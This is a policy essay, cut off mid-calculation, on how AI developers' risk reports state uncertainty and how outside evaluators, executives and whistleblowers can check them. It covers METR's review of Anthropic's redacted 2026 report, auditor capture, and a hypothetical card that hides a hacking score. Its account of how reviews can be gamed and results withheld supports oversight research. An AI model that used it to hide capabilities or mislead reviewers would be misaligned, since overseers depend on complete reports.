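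Vague warnings can make people more cautious, though not always for good reason. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 1,122 people read a short text containing a statistic, such as an estimate that 1,484,000 people were unemployed in the United Kingdom. One group saw only the estimate. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Across the topics, average trust in the number on a seven-point scale was 4.52 for the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence.

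The unemployment range was only about 5% either way, so a drop of a full point in trust looks excessive. In a second experiment, the researchers halved and doubled the range, and changed "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot". These changes didn't significantly affect how uncertain people thought the figure was. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that people may not have had enough context to tell whether a numerical range was wide. This is a good reason to print the limit beside the range in a system card. Most readers learn little from "between 15 and 25" unless the card adds "our limit was 20", which shows them that the true value could be above or below the limit.

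The effect of a range was smaller when the researchers tested 1,531 readers of a real *BBC News* article. Adding a range to the unemployment rate made the figure seem slightly more uncertain but did not affect trust in it.

Developers may fear that admitting uncertainty will damage their credibility. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" slightly reduced trust in the figure but not in the people who produced it. Saying only that the figure was uncertain could reduce trust in both.

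These results apply best to the margin of error on a test score. Most limitations in a risk document concern the evidence behind the score, such as a weak prompt or an unrealistic task. Kerr and colleagues treat that as a separate kind of uncertainty and did not test it.

### When a warning changes the adviser

A warning can also affect the person who gives it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) studied this with jars of coins, and Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the full design. The 147 students were either estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds, or advisers, who could examine it closely and suggest a value. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and in one group a note in large bold type directly below the suggestion disclosed this.

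The jars contained $18.16 on average. Advisers with this conflict of interest suggested $20.16 when the conflict was hidden and $24.16 when it was disclosed. Estimators who saw the note appeared to discount the advice more, but not by enough to offset the higher suggestions. Their average error was $6.69, compared with $5.14 when the conflict was hidden, and they tended to earn less.

The students generally underestimated the value of the coins, so distrusting high advice could make their estimates less accurate. A second experiment avoided this problem by using local house prices and giving its 261 participants more information. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that estimators again earned less when the conflict was disclosed.

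Loewenstein and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice, or they may feel that a warning entitles them to give biased advice. In a further study, people judged misleading advice to be less unethical when it followed a disclosure. By analogy, a developer that has published a general disclaimer may feel freer to write a confident conclusion. The analogy is imperfect, because a conflict of interest differs from a weakness in a test, and a developer's commercial interest is already well known.

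The laboratory evidence on disclosing conflicts of interest is also mixed. Cain and Banker (2020) note in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduced the harm in some experiments. They are sceptical of these results because the experiments often made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying.

Even a specific warning may not be enough. Cain's dissertation describes a small test in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some learned whether the person who suggested it wanted a high or low answer. Others read only that the person might want to influence them "one way or another". Neither warning had a significant effect, and the students' answers still shifted towards the suggested numbers. The warnings didn't give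 students a better number to use, which is another reason for a developer to give a corrected range as well as admitting that its score is probably too low.

### How US courts recognise boilerplate

American courts have had to decide what counts as a real warning because giving one can protect a company legally. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 shields listed companies from some investor lawsuits over forecasts that turn out to be wrong. One way to qualify is to accompany the forecast with "meaningful cautionary statements" that identify important factors that could make actual results differ.

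Investors sued Harman International, which sold personal navigation devices, alleging that it had made optimistic forecasts while knowing that its stock of devices was obsolete. Harman had warned that its forecasts were "not guarantees of future performance". The D.C. Circuit (2015), a federal appeals court, ruled that the investors had plausibly alleged that the warnings were misleading, but it did not decide whether the allegations were true. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2015), the court's test requires a warning to be specific to the company, tailored to the forecast and consistent with the facts at the time.

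The statement "Our tests may not capture everything the model can do" would do badly against a similar standard, because it could appear in any company's system card and isn't tied to a particular conclusion. It would be worse if the developer's own staff had already got a higher score with better tools, because the developer would then be presenting a known result as a possibility. Pillsbury's *When is a cautionary statement not meaningful* makes the same point about company forecasts, which get no legal protection from a warning of a "possible" risk if the company knows that the risk is already occurring.

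FindLaw's *Securities Litigation* describes an earlier case in which a judge declined to require companies to warn of every factor that might later prove a forecast wrong. AI developers could reasonably expect the same allowance for weaknesses they could not have foreseen, but not for ones they knew about and left out.

The comparison is limited because the securities rule covers forecasts, whereas "the model cannot break into a company network" is a claim about the present. The rule also gives companies a reason to write specific warnings, because good ones protect them in court. Neither the Code nor SB 53 offers AI developers a similar reward.

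### Unread warnings and convenient ones

One objection is that people skip the limitations. *PRISMA for Abstracts*, a set of reporting guidelines for medical reviews, notes that readers start with the abstract and often stop there. Readers of a system card hundreds of pages long are probably no more likely to read all of it.

The usual remedy is to put the limitation beside the claim, which is better than putting it in an appendix, but the experiments suggest it may not be enough. Yavchitz and colleagues put their limitations immediately before the conclusion, and the note in the coin experiment was hard to miss. A developer could instead build the limitation into the claim: "The model stayed below our limit when we stopped it after eight hours, but might have passed it with more time." Someone who reads only that sentence will know the most important weakness. Such a sentence has room for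 only one or two limitations, so the developer should choose those most likely to change the verdict.

Stating limitations can also be useful even if the public never reads them. Loewenstein and colleagues note that when health and safety disclosures do good, they more often change the behaviour of the organisations making them than that of readers. For example, a developer that doesn't want to admit that ten attempts ran out of time can run them for longer.

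The other objection is that stating limitations protects the author. After an accident, a developer can point to its disclaimer and blame the customer for ignoring it. In US securities law, many courts have read the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 as protecting even a company that knew its forecast was false, as long as it attached an adequate warning.

A limitation is less convenient for its author when it says what the author will do and what would trigger it. The invented developer above has committed to retest by 1 June and to switch off the hacking tools if the result is bad. If it does neither, anyone can see that it broke its word. If it had said only that testing "cannot rule out all risks", it would have had no commitment to break. The Code's duty to reassess similarly gives the AI Office a commitment to check.

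A candid developer takes on more obligations than an evasive one. If one developer lists ten precise conditions in its Model Report and a competitor lists two vague ones, the first will probably have to update its report more often. The AI Office could reduce this disadvantage by asking developers what observation would show that each condition had occurred, and by sending back any condition for which they have no answer.

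## What does an independent reviewer's sign-off establish?

Statements of limitations, like templates and test plans, depend on what the developer knows and is willing to write down, so a reader who doubts the developer's knowledge or candor will want an outsider to review the evidence. An outsider's sign-off can establish that a document's conclusion follows from evidence the public cannot see, but only if the outsider saw that evidence and was free to disagree. Much of what developers call independent review does not meet both conditions.

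### Four things called independent review

"We worked with independent experts" could describe one phone call or three months inside the company. What a reader may infer depends on what the experts did:

| What the outsider did | What a reader may infer | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Appeared by name in the document | The two organisations had some contact about the model | Whether the outsider tested anything, and what it thought |
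| Ran a test | The model got this score under these conditions | Whether it was the right test, and what other tests showed |
| Reviewed the developer's reasoning | The argument holds, or doesn't, if its facts are true | Whether the facts are true and complete |
| Attested to the conclusion | The reviewer examined the evidence and reached the same conclusion | Whatever the reviewer did not see, and how competent and independent it is |

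When Google named the UK AI Security Institute among those that had checked Gemini 2.5 Pro, the public learned that a check had taken place, but not what the institute had found. SB 53 requires little more, since a developer could meet its rule on outside evaluators by writing "one firm tested the model for two days".

A test by an outsider is worth much more, but the tester still depends on the developer for some facts. For instance, the tester cannot easily tell whether it received the same version that customers will get. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before release, and according to its *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made it more confident that the results were not misleading. The checklist is a sensible precaution, but it relies on answers from the company under test.

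A reviewer can agree with a developer that a risk is low without finding the developer's argument adequate. METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR (2026) added that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. But more evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research, so METR agreed that the risk was very low. Anthropic could therefore truthfully advertise METR's agreement, even though METR had found the report's evidence inadequate.

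The same review found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey about the model had mistakenly counted one missing answer as a "no". But METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to keep other evidence, such as its internal research tests, out of the report. The review therefore does not show that METR approved of what the report left out.

Accountants have labels for these differences. In an audit, they give "reasonable assurance" that the accounts are free of material error. In a review, which involves less work, they give "limited assurance". They can also carry out procedures agreed with the client and report what they found without giving an opinion. AI evaluators have no such settled labels, so readers have to work out the level of assurance from whatever the reviewer discloses about its access.

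In the earlier set of 100 models, 76 safe ones and 14 unsafe ones got reassuring reports, so each such report warranted 84% confidence. Suppose a reviewer with full access signs 72 of the 76 reports on safe models and only 4 of the 14 on unsafe ones. Of the 76 signed reports, 72 are then on safe models, so a signed report warrants about 95% confidence. Now suppose another reviewer reads only the finished reports, and the unsafe models passed because of weak tests that sound adequate in the reports. This reviewer might sign nine in ten reports of each kind, which would leave the confidence warranted by a signed report at 84%.

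### Sign-off inside the company

Executives and directors can also put their names to a risk document. Measure 8.1 of the EU Code, by Samwald and colleagues, requires a company to allocate responsibility for its systemic risks across the organisation and to describe the allocation in its framework. For example, a head of research might own a risk, a chief risk officer might monitor how well the owner handles it, a board committee might oversee the whole process, and an internal auditor might assure the board that the process works. An official who finds a bad Model Report will know from the framework whom to ask about it, but Measure 8.1 does not require any of these people to vouch for a particular report.

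American law goes further for company accounts. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must personally certify each annual and quarterly report, and knowingly signing a false certificate is a crime. They state that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false or misleading statement, and that the accounts fairly present the company's condition. They also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls and confirm that they have told the auditors about any significant weakness in them.

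A certificate for a risk document might read like this:

> I have read the full report and the results behind it. To my knowledge, the report leaves out nothing that would change its conclusion. I have told our outside evaluators about every serious weakness I know of in our tests.

An executive who has to sign this certificate has a personal reason to question the safety team first. Its last sentence may be the most useful, because an evaluator with a few weeks on site could easily miss a weakness that the staff have known about for months. But the certificate covers only what the signatory knows. An Anthropic executive could have signed the February report in good faith without knowing that the biology filters were off on the contractor platforms.

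Anthropic's August report contains a more unusual internal check, a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". A model may well spot gaps in an argument, but Claude is hardly an independent reviewer here, because Anthropic trained it and the assessment concerns whether Anthropic's models might work against people.

### What the EU Code requires of outside evaluators

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires a company to have qualified independent evaluators test its model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. A company is exempt if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if the company looked for a qualified evaluator early enough and could not find one. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. A company that uses the second exemption must treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty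 when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Evaluators must know the field in question, such as virology or network security, and have experience testing models. They must also keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets. Under Appendix 3.4, the company should give them adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, versions with the fewest safeguards and some of its internal workings. It should also provide earlier test results, computing power and engineering help. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most risks and methods. The company must not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without their permission, which makes it harder to train the next model on their questions.

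Measure 7.4 requires the company to include any available reports from its outside evaluators in the Model Report, and to explain why it chose those evaluators. Including a report doesn't mean the company endorses it, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, within their duties of confidentiality. If an evaluator disagrees with the company, the AI Office can therefore read the disagreement in the evaluator's own words.

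These rules are quite strong, but they concern tests. The Code does not require an outsider to state whether the company's overall conclusion follows from all the evidence. Even if an evaluator runs an excellent biology test, the company could base its conclusion mostly on other results that the evaluator never saw.

### METR's months inside Anthropic

The fullest public case of outside review so far began with the risk report that Anthropic published on 14 August 2026. Among other things, the report examined whether AI had started to speed up AI research, because dangerous abilities could then arrive faster than safeguards. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document, notes that Anthropic still rated this risk "low" but with less confidence, since its best tests had become too easy for its models. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises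 AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products. Anthropic told the public that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The factor of two was Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets it if it sees or expects its models' overall abilities improving twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and if the speed-up plausibly comes from AI automating that research. Because expected progress also counts, a sentence about current speed could not by itself settle whether Anthropic had met the threshold.

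METR had started work inside Anthropic two days before the report came out. Between 12 August and 29 October, its staff put in the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, but Anthropic let them use its models for free, mostly for data analysis. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and a private version of the August report. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself.

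*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version than in the public one. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

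A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the figure of 1.97 has a standard error of 0.3, and let Φ be the cumulative normal distribution. The chance that the true factor is above 2 is then:

1 − Φ((2 − 1.97) / 0.3) = 1 − Φ(0.1) ≈ 46%

Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower the odds somewhat. Still, someone who read "not yet by a factor of 2" would be unlikely to guess that the odds might be close to even.

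METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because an early-warning threshold is supposed to come before serious danger. But someone who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic about the risk would have missed the second finding, which is more important.

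METR gave its own estimate of the speed-up in a companion document published the same day. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The benchmark evidence gave an estimate of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR's guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up was even more tentative.

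Early that month, before or around the time METR published, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argued on 6 November that the company had already met it. On 10 November Anthropic amended its filing for a stock market listing to say that it had. It based this on the progress it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Those grounds are sufficient under its policy, but Anthropic and METR still disagree on whether the models had crossed the threshold by July.

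### What the review corrected, and what stays on trust

The public learned from METR that Anthropic's private doubts were greater than its public sentence suggested. Only someone who had read both versions could have pointed this out, and no template or statement of limitations would have done it as reliably. The review may also have influenced Anthropic's statement of 10 November. The order of events is consistent with that, but Anthropic had its own data and was already moving toward that position in its first filing.

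Anyone who relied on the August wording had no correction for twelve weeks. If the models really were improving at double speed, they made as much progress in that time as they used to make in nearly six months.

Readers still have to take most of METR's reasons on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check but defended them on the grounds that the material was commercially sensitive. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much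 more than would be ideal".

Anthropic's reason is serious. If the redacted details show how to speed up AI research, publishing them could worsen the danger under review. But the same details would also help competitors take Anthropic's customers, and an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic made any particular redaction for safety or for commercial reasons.

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. But they cannot tell whether they would have interpreted the missing evidence as METR did. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. According to Cotra, the redactions cover METR's reasons for thinking that AI is causing most of the continuing speed-up, one of the two conditions for the threshold. Readers therefore have to take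 that judgement almost entirely on trust.

The terms of review also varied more than a headline could convey. METR reviewed another section of the same August report, on models that might work against people, under quite different conditions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight. Five days before it appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced a third arrangement:

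| | Misalignment review, 20 October | Acceleration assessment, 5 November | Terms announced on 15 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR could see | Only Anthropic's internal report | The private report, internal data and staff | Internal information and tools, much as an employee would |
| Anthropic's power over the text | To veto it or redact any part; it used neither | To redact any non-public information; it removed most of the key evidence | No veto; redactions only in narrow categories set in advance |
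| What METR could disclose about redactions | That there were none | That they existed, and whether findings depended on them | Also whether it thinks them justified |

The October terms, as written, are the best of the three. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now have desks and equipment at Anthropic. But a reader who remembered that announcement in November could easily have assumed that Anthropic's power to redact the acceleration assessment was as narrow, when in fact Anthropic could redact anything non-public.

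Redactions do not always matter this much. METR (2025) compared the redacted and unredacted drafts of an earlier Anthropic report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work, and found the redactions justified on balance. Because a competent reviewer had seen both versions, a reader could accept that finding much as a shareholder accepts an auditor's. But METR warned that its practices at the time would not be reliable against a developer that tried to game the review.

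### Gujarat's pollution auditors

A reviewer who sees everything may still have reasons to be lenient. The best experiment on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the pollution authority had long required heavily polluting factories to submit yearly reports from outside auditors. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported bad news could expect to lose the client.

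*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial that the researchers ran with the authority at 473 plants. About half the plants kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of these plants. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

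Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A clean report was therefore almost useless as evidence of compliance. Out of every 100 plants, 93 had clean reports, but only 41 were within the limit. Even if all 41 were among the 93, a clean report would justify only 44% confidence that a plant complied, compared with 41% from the overall compliance rate alone.

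Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests that the old system, rather than unusually dishonest auditors, caused the false reports. Factories under the new system also responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones.

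The trial simultaneously changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked them, so it cannot show which change had the most effect. Checking was also easier in the trial than it would be for AI, because a chimney reading has a right answer that a second engineer can find within days, whereas nobody can go back and measure whether the catastrophic risk from a model was "low".

### Who chooses, pays and checks AI evaluators?

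AI developers mostly choose their own evaluators, as Gujarat's factories did. Anthropic picked METR, and also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Its stated criteria are sensible: evaluators should have expertise in testing frontier models, hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic itself decides whether an evaluator meets them.

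Payment is less of a problem for METR, which is funded by donations, has a conflict-of-interest policy and discloses that companies give it access and free use of their models. However, it cannot evaluate frontier models without access, which a developer can withdraw as easily as a factory could change auditors. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that its relations with the companies had shaped the process and some of its judgements.

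Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the standards that apply to accountants would probably require METR to withdraw, because its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove those supervisors.

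METR's November review is some evidence against the strongest version of the argument Gyges published in September. METR publicly criticised a client's wording days before the client amended its share listing documents, even though the client could have ended the relationship. A fully captured auditor would not have done that. But one public disagreement doesn't show how many milder ones METR settled in private, and the point about authority is still valid.

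Nobody rechecks METR's work, which is the part of the Gujarat reform that AI developers have copied least. For tests with a numerical score, rechecking is fairly easy. A regulator could have a second team repeat a random quarter of an evaluator's tests. If the evaluator had shaded four results in the developer's favour, the chance of catching at least one would be:

1 − 0.75^4 ≈ 68%

This works only if another team can rerun the tests. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, similarly says that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. A judgement like METR's on acceleration is harder to repeat because it draws partly on interviews. The nearest equivalent would be for a second group to examine the same unredacted evidence and write down its own conclusion before reading METR's. If the two agreed, the public would have a better reason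 to accept a conclusion based on evidence it cannot see.

### Proposals for frontier AI auditing, and three objections

Amodei proposed in September 2026 that every frontier company give embedded evaluators ongoing access, so that the evaluators can report incidents and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, have pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. These promises concern access and leave the companies free to choose whom to admit.

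*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed plan. It defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. Its four "AI Assurance Levels" range from an audit of particular systems over a limited period to continuous verification that would hold up even if the developer tried to deceive the auditors. It recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the next one up as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Readers could tell from the level how thorough the review was, as they already can from accountants' labels. They could also tell how vulnerable it was to the gaming METR warns about, since reviews at the lower levels assume some good faith.

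Pledges and labels don't settle who appoints the auditor. Gujarat's method of appointing auditors would apply fairly directly to AI. Developers would pay into a common fund in proportion to their computing power or revenue, and a public body would assign each of them an evaluator from an approved list, excluding anyone with a conflict of interest. In Europe, the AI Office would be a natural candidate for this role, though the Code lets companies choose their own evaluators.

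The usual objection is cost. METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks and concentrated on one of the four dangers in Anthropic's report. Giving all four dangers the same attention, three times a year, at nine developers would take:

2.5 people × 11 weeks × 4 dangers × 3 reports × 9 developers = 2,970 person-weeks

That is about 65 people working 46 weeks a year. Their salaries would be trivial compared with the cost of training frontier models, so cost is a weak objection for the largest companies. The objection is stronger for a small developer that has just crossed a computing threshold, but a common fund with contributions scaled to revenue would largely answer it.

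Finding the 65 people would be harder. They need to understand frontier models well enough to notice a flawed test, and the companies under review pay such people very well. Evaluators who have never worked at an AI company may lack this expertise, while those who have worked at one are likely to have the friendships that worry Gyges. Random assignment would also sometimes send a virologist's team to a cybersecurity problem, so a regulator would have to draw separately within each field, where the list might have only three or four names. Even with a list that short, a developer would have less influence over its evaluators than if it chose them itself, but everyone in such a small pool could easily know each other.

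The strongest objection is that every additional reviewer could leak a training method or a way to make a pathogen. Embedded staff who move from one developer to the next could also carry ideas with them, even if they try not to. Banning them from working for a competitor for a year or two would help, but it would worsen the shortage of reviewers. Keeping the review inside one secure office reduces the risk of leaks, but the public then gets only the verdict, as it largely did in November.

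A regulator with only twenty qualified reviewers would probably do better to have them examine the evidence for one or two safety claims from each risk document in full than to have them review every danger at every developer superficially. The regulator would pick the claims at random after the developer had committed to the text, so developers would have to prepare every claim as though an outsider might check it. The published sign-off would name the claims that reviewers had checked.

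## Can employees correct a misleading document from inside?

Employees may know about tests that outside evaluators don't, because evaluators usually learn about a test from the developer. They may also have seen a conclusion become more reassuring from one draft to the next. California and the EU now protect many such employees if they report what they know, but neither gives them a way to correct the document themselves. Their reports go to managers or officials, and the public sees a correction only if a manager or official acts.

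### What insiders know

In the earlier example of 20 developers, readers couldn't tell the four that withheld a worrying biology result from the five that never ran the test. But people at each of those four had set up the test and read the score.

Employees may also know when editing has made a conclusion sound more certain. Anyone at Anthropic who had read both versions of its August 2026 risk report knew that the public one sounded more certain, as METR later revealed. Outsiders rarely get to see such differences. This one didn't mean that anyone at Anthropic should have gone to the authorities, since a company can honestly shorten a complicated estimate.

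An employee can't report a weakness that nobody has noticed, such as the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms before staff discovered them. Employees can also be wrong. An engineer who notices that a result was left out may not know that a software fault had made it meaningless, so a report is a good reason to investigate but doesn't settle what happened.

### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 gives its broadest protection to "covered employees", those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures someone, and harmful theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis, finds the definition of covered employees unclear. A court may have to decide whether it includes everyone who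 works on information security, because they help prevent theft, or only the few people on a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks.

Under SB 53, a covered employee may make a report if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Members of Congress may not count as a "federal authority", according to LawAI, and journalists are not on the list.

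Large developers must also provide an internal channel that covered employees can use anonymously. Each month, the company must tell an employee who has submitted a concern how its investigation is going and what it has done. At least once a quarter, it must share the concerns and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing. Without these quarterly reports, directors might never learn that staff dispute a published conclusion, but customers may already have relied on the document for three months by the time directors receive one.

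An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation. Someone who reports an honest hunch could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under this part of the law if the company punished them. Anonymity may not help much either. If only three people saw a test result, a manager can probably guess which of them reported it, and LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid companies from trying to find out.

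If the company fires the employee and the employee sues, the employee must show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. This helps the employee considerably, because the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives. A court can also temporarily halt the retaliation, and must consider the effect on other employees when deciding whether to do so. It can award legal fees to an employee who wins.

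Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law, still protects other staff. It covers any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the employer has broken the law and reports this to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. The California Legislature expressly preserved this right for violations of SB 53. Because SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, LawAI concludes that any employee can report one. Being a "covered employee" may therefore matter little to someone who wants to correct a risk document, though it matters a great deal to someone who thinks a model is dangerous but cannot point to a broken rule.

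### An engineer finds a missing test

Suppose an engineer maintains the software that runs a large developer's safety tests. The company's framework sets a limit of 20 successes in a test of 50 simulated network break-ins. The engineer sees in the logs that a new model completed 23 break-ins. A week later, the safety team repeats the test with fewer hacking tools, and the model completes 16. In the system card, the company reports only the second score and concludes that "the model stayed below our limit in testing".

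The engineer is probably not a covered employee, but has reasonable cause to believe that this sentence is misleading. The company may also have broken its duty to summarise the results of assessments under its framework, since the first run looks like one of them. The general law therefore protects the engineer for telling a manager or the Attorney General. If it turns out that a bug leaked the answers to the model in the first run, the card may not have been misleading, but the engineer would still be protected as long as the belief was reasonable at the time.

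Small changes to the facts can change the answer:

| Change to the example | Likely position in California |
|---|---|
| The card reports both runs accurately, but the engineer thinks the model is too dangerous to release | Probably no protection, because there is no violation to report and the engineer is not a covered employee |
| A member of the team that assesses hacking risk gives the same warning | Protection, if there is reasonable cause to believe that the danger is catastrophic |
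| The engineer is a contractor | Generally no protection, though a court might treat a long-term, full-time contractor as an employee |
| The engineer gives the logs to a journalist | No explicit protection |

If the engineer goes to the Attorney General, that office has to work out whether the two runs were comparable. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that advises AI company insiders, analyzed the bill in *Some Thoughts on SB 53* and called it critical to give the office running the state's whistleblower hotline the technical capacity to judge such claims. If the Attorney General's office finds a violation, it can sue the company for a civil penalty.

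Readers of the system card may learn nothing from any of this. Reports from covered employees are exempt from California's public records law, and from 2027 the Attorney General will publish only anonymised, combined figures about them. A purchasing manager could rely on the score of 16 for months while officials investigate the missing score of 23. Raising the problem inside the company could be much faster, because a company that accepts the engineer's point can add the missing score to the card the same day.

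### The European reporting tool

Measure 8.3 of the EU Code treats whistleblower policies and non-retaliation as examples of a healthy risk culture. A signatory that has both can cite them as signs that staff are free to raise concerns, but an employee who is fired needs legally binding protection. That protection comes from the EU's whistleblower directive, Directive 2019/1937, which Article 87 of the AI Act extends to people who report breaches of the act.

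The AI Office opened its own reporting channel at the end of November 2025. People who can use it include employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can write anonymously in any EU language and attach documents, and a secure inbox lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who they are (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Others can use a separate complaints tool, but they have to identify themselves (European Commission, *AI Act Complaints Tool*).

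Legal protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act came later than the Commission's whistleblower tool. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) gave the protection's starting date as 2 August 2026. For about eight months before that, people could use the tool but had to rely mainly on anonymity and any other protection under national law.

The European arrangement would handle the missing test better than California's in some ways. A contractor could report the omission, and the AI Office could compare the logs with the unredacted Model Report, which should include all relevant results. California's Attorney General doesn't automatically receive such a report. The directive also protects people who go public, but only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent.

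But the tool is for reporting breaches of the AI Act, and leaving a result out of a Model Report departs from a voluntary code, which doesn't necessarily breach the Act. The directive also works through the national laws of EU countries. An engineer employed in San Francisco could probably send the AI Office a report, but would have difficulty using European law to get their job back if fired for it.

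### Is California's protection too narrow?

SB 53 originally protected more people. The March 2025 version counted contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers as employees if they helped to assess or manage critical risks, according to ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025). The San Francisco Public Press reported in December 2025 that legislators had narrowed the definition between 2 and 5 September, shortly before the final vote. Governor Newsom's expert group had recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees.

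Contractors matter because developers often use them for safety testing. Suppose five people know about a withheld result and four are contractors. Each has a 10% chance of reporting it if the law protects them and a 2% chance if it doesn't. If the law protected all five, the chance that at least one would report it is:

1 − 0.90^5 ≈ 41%

If it protects only the employee, the chance is:

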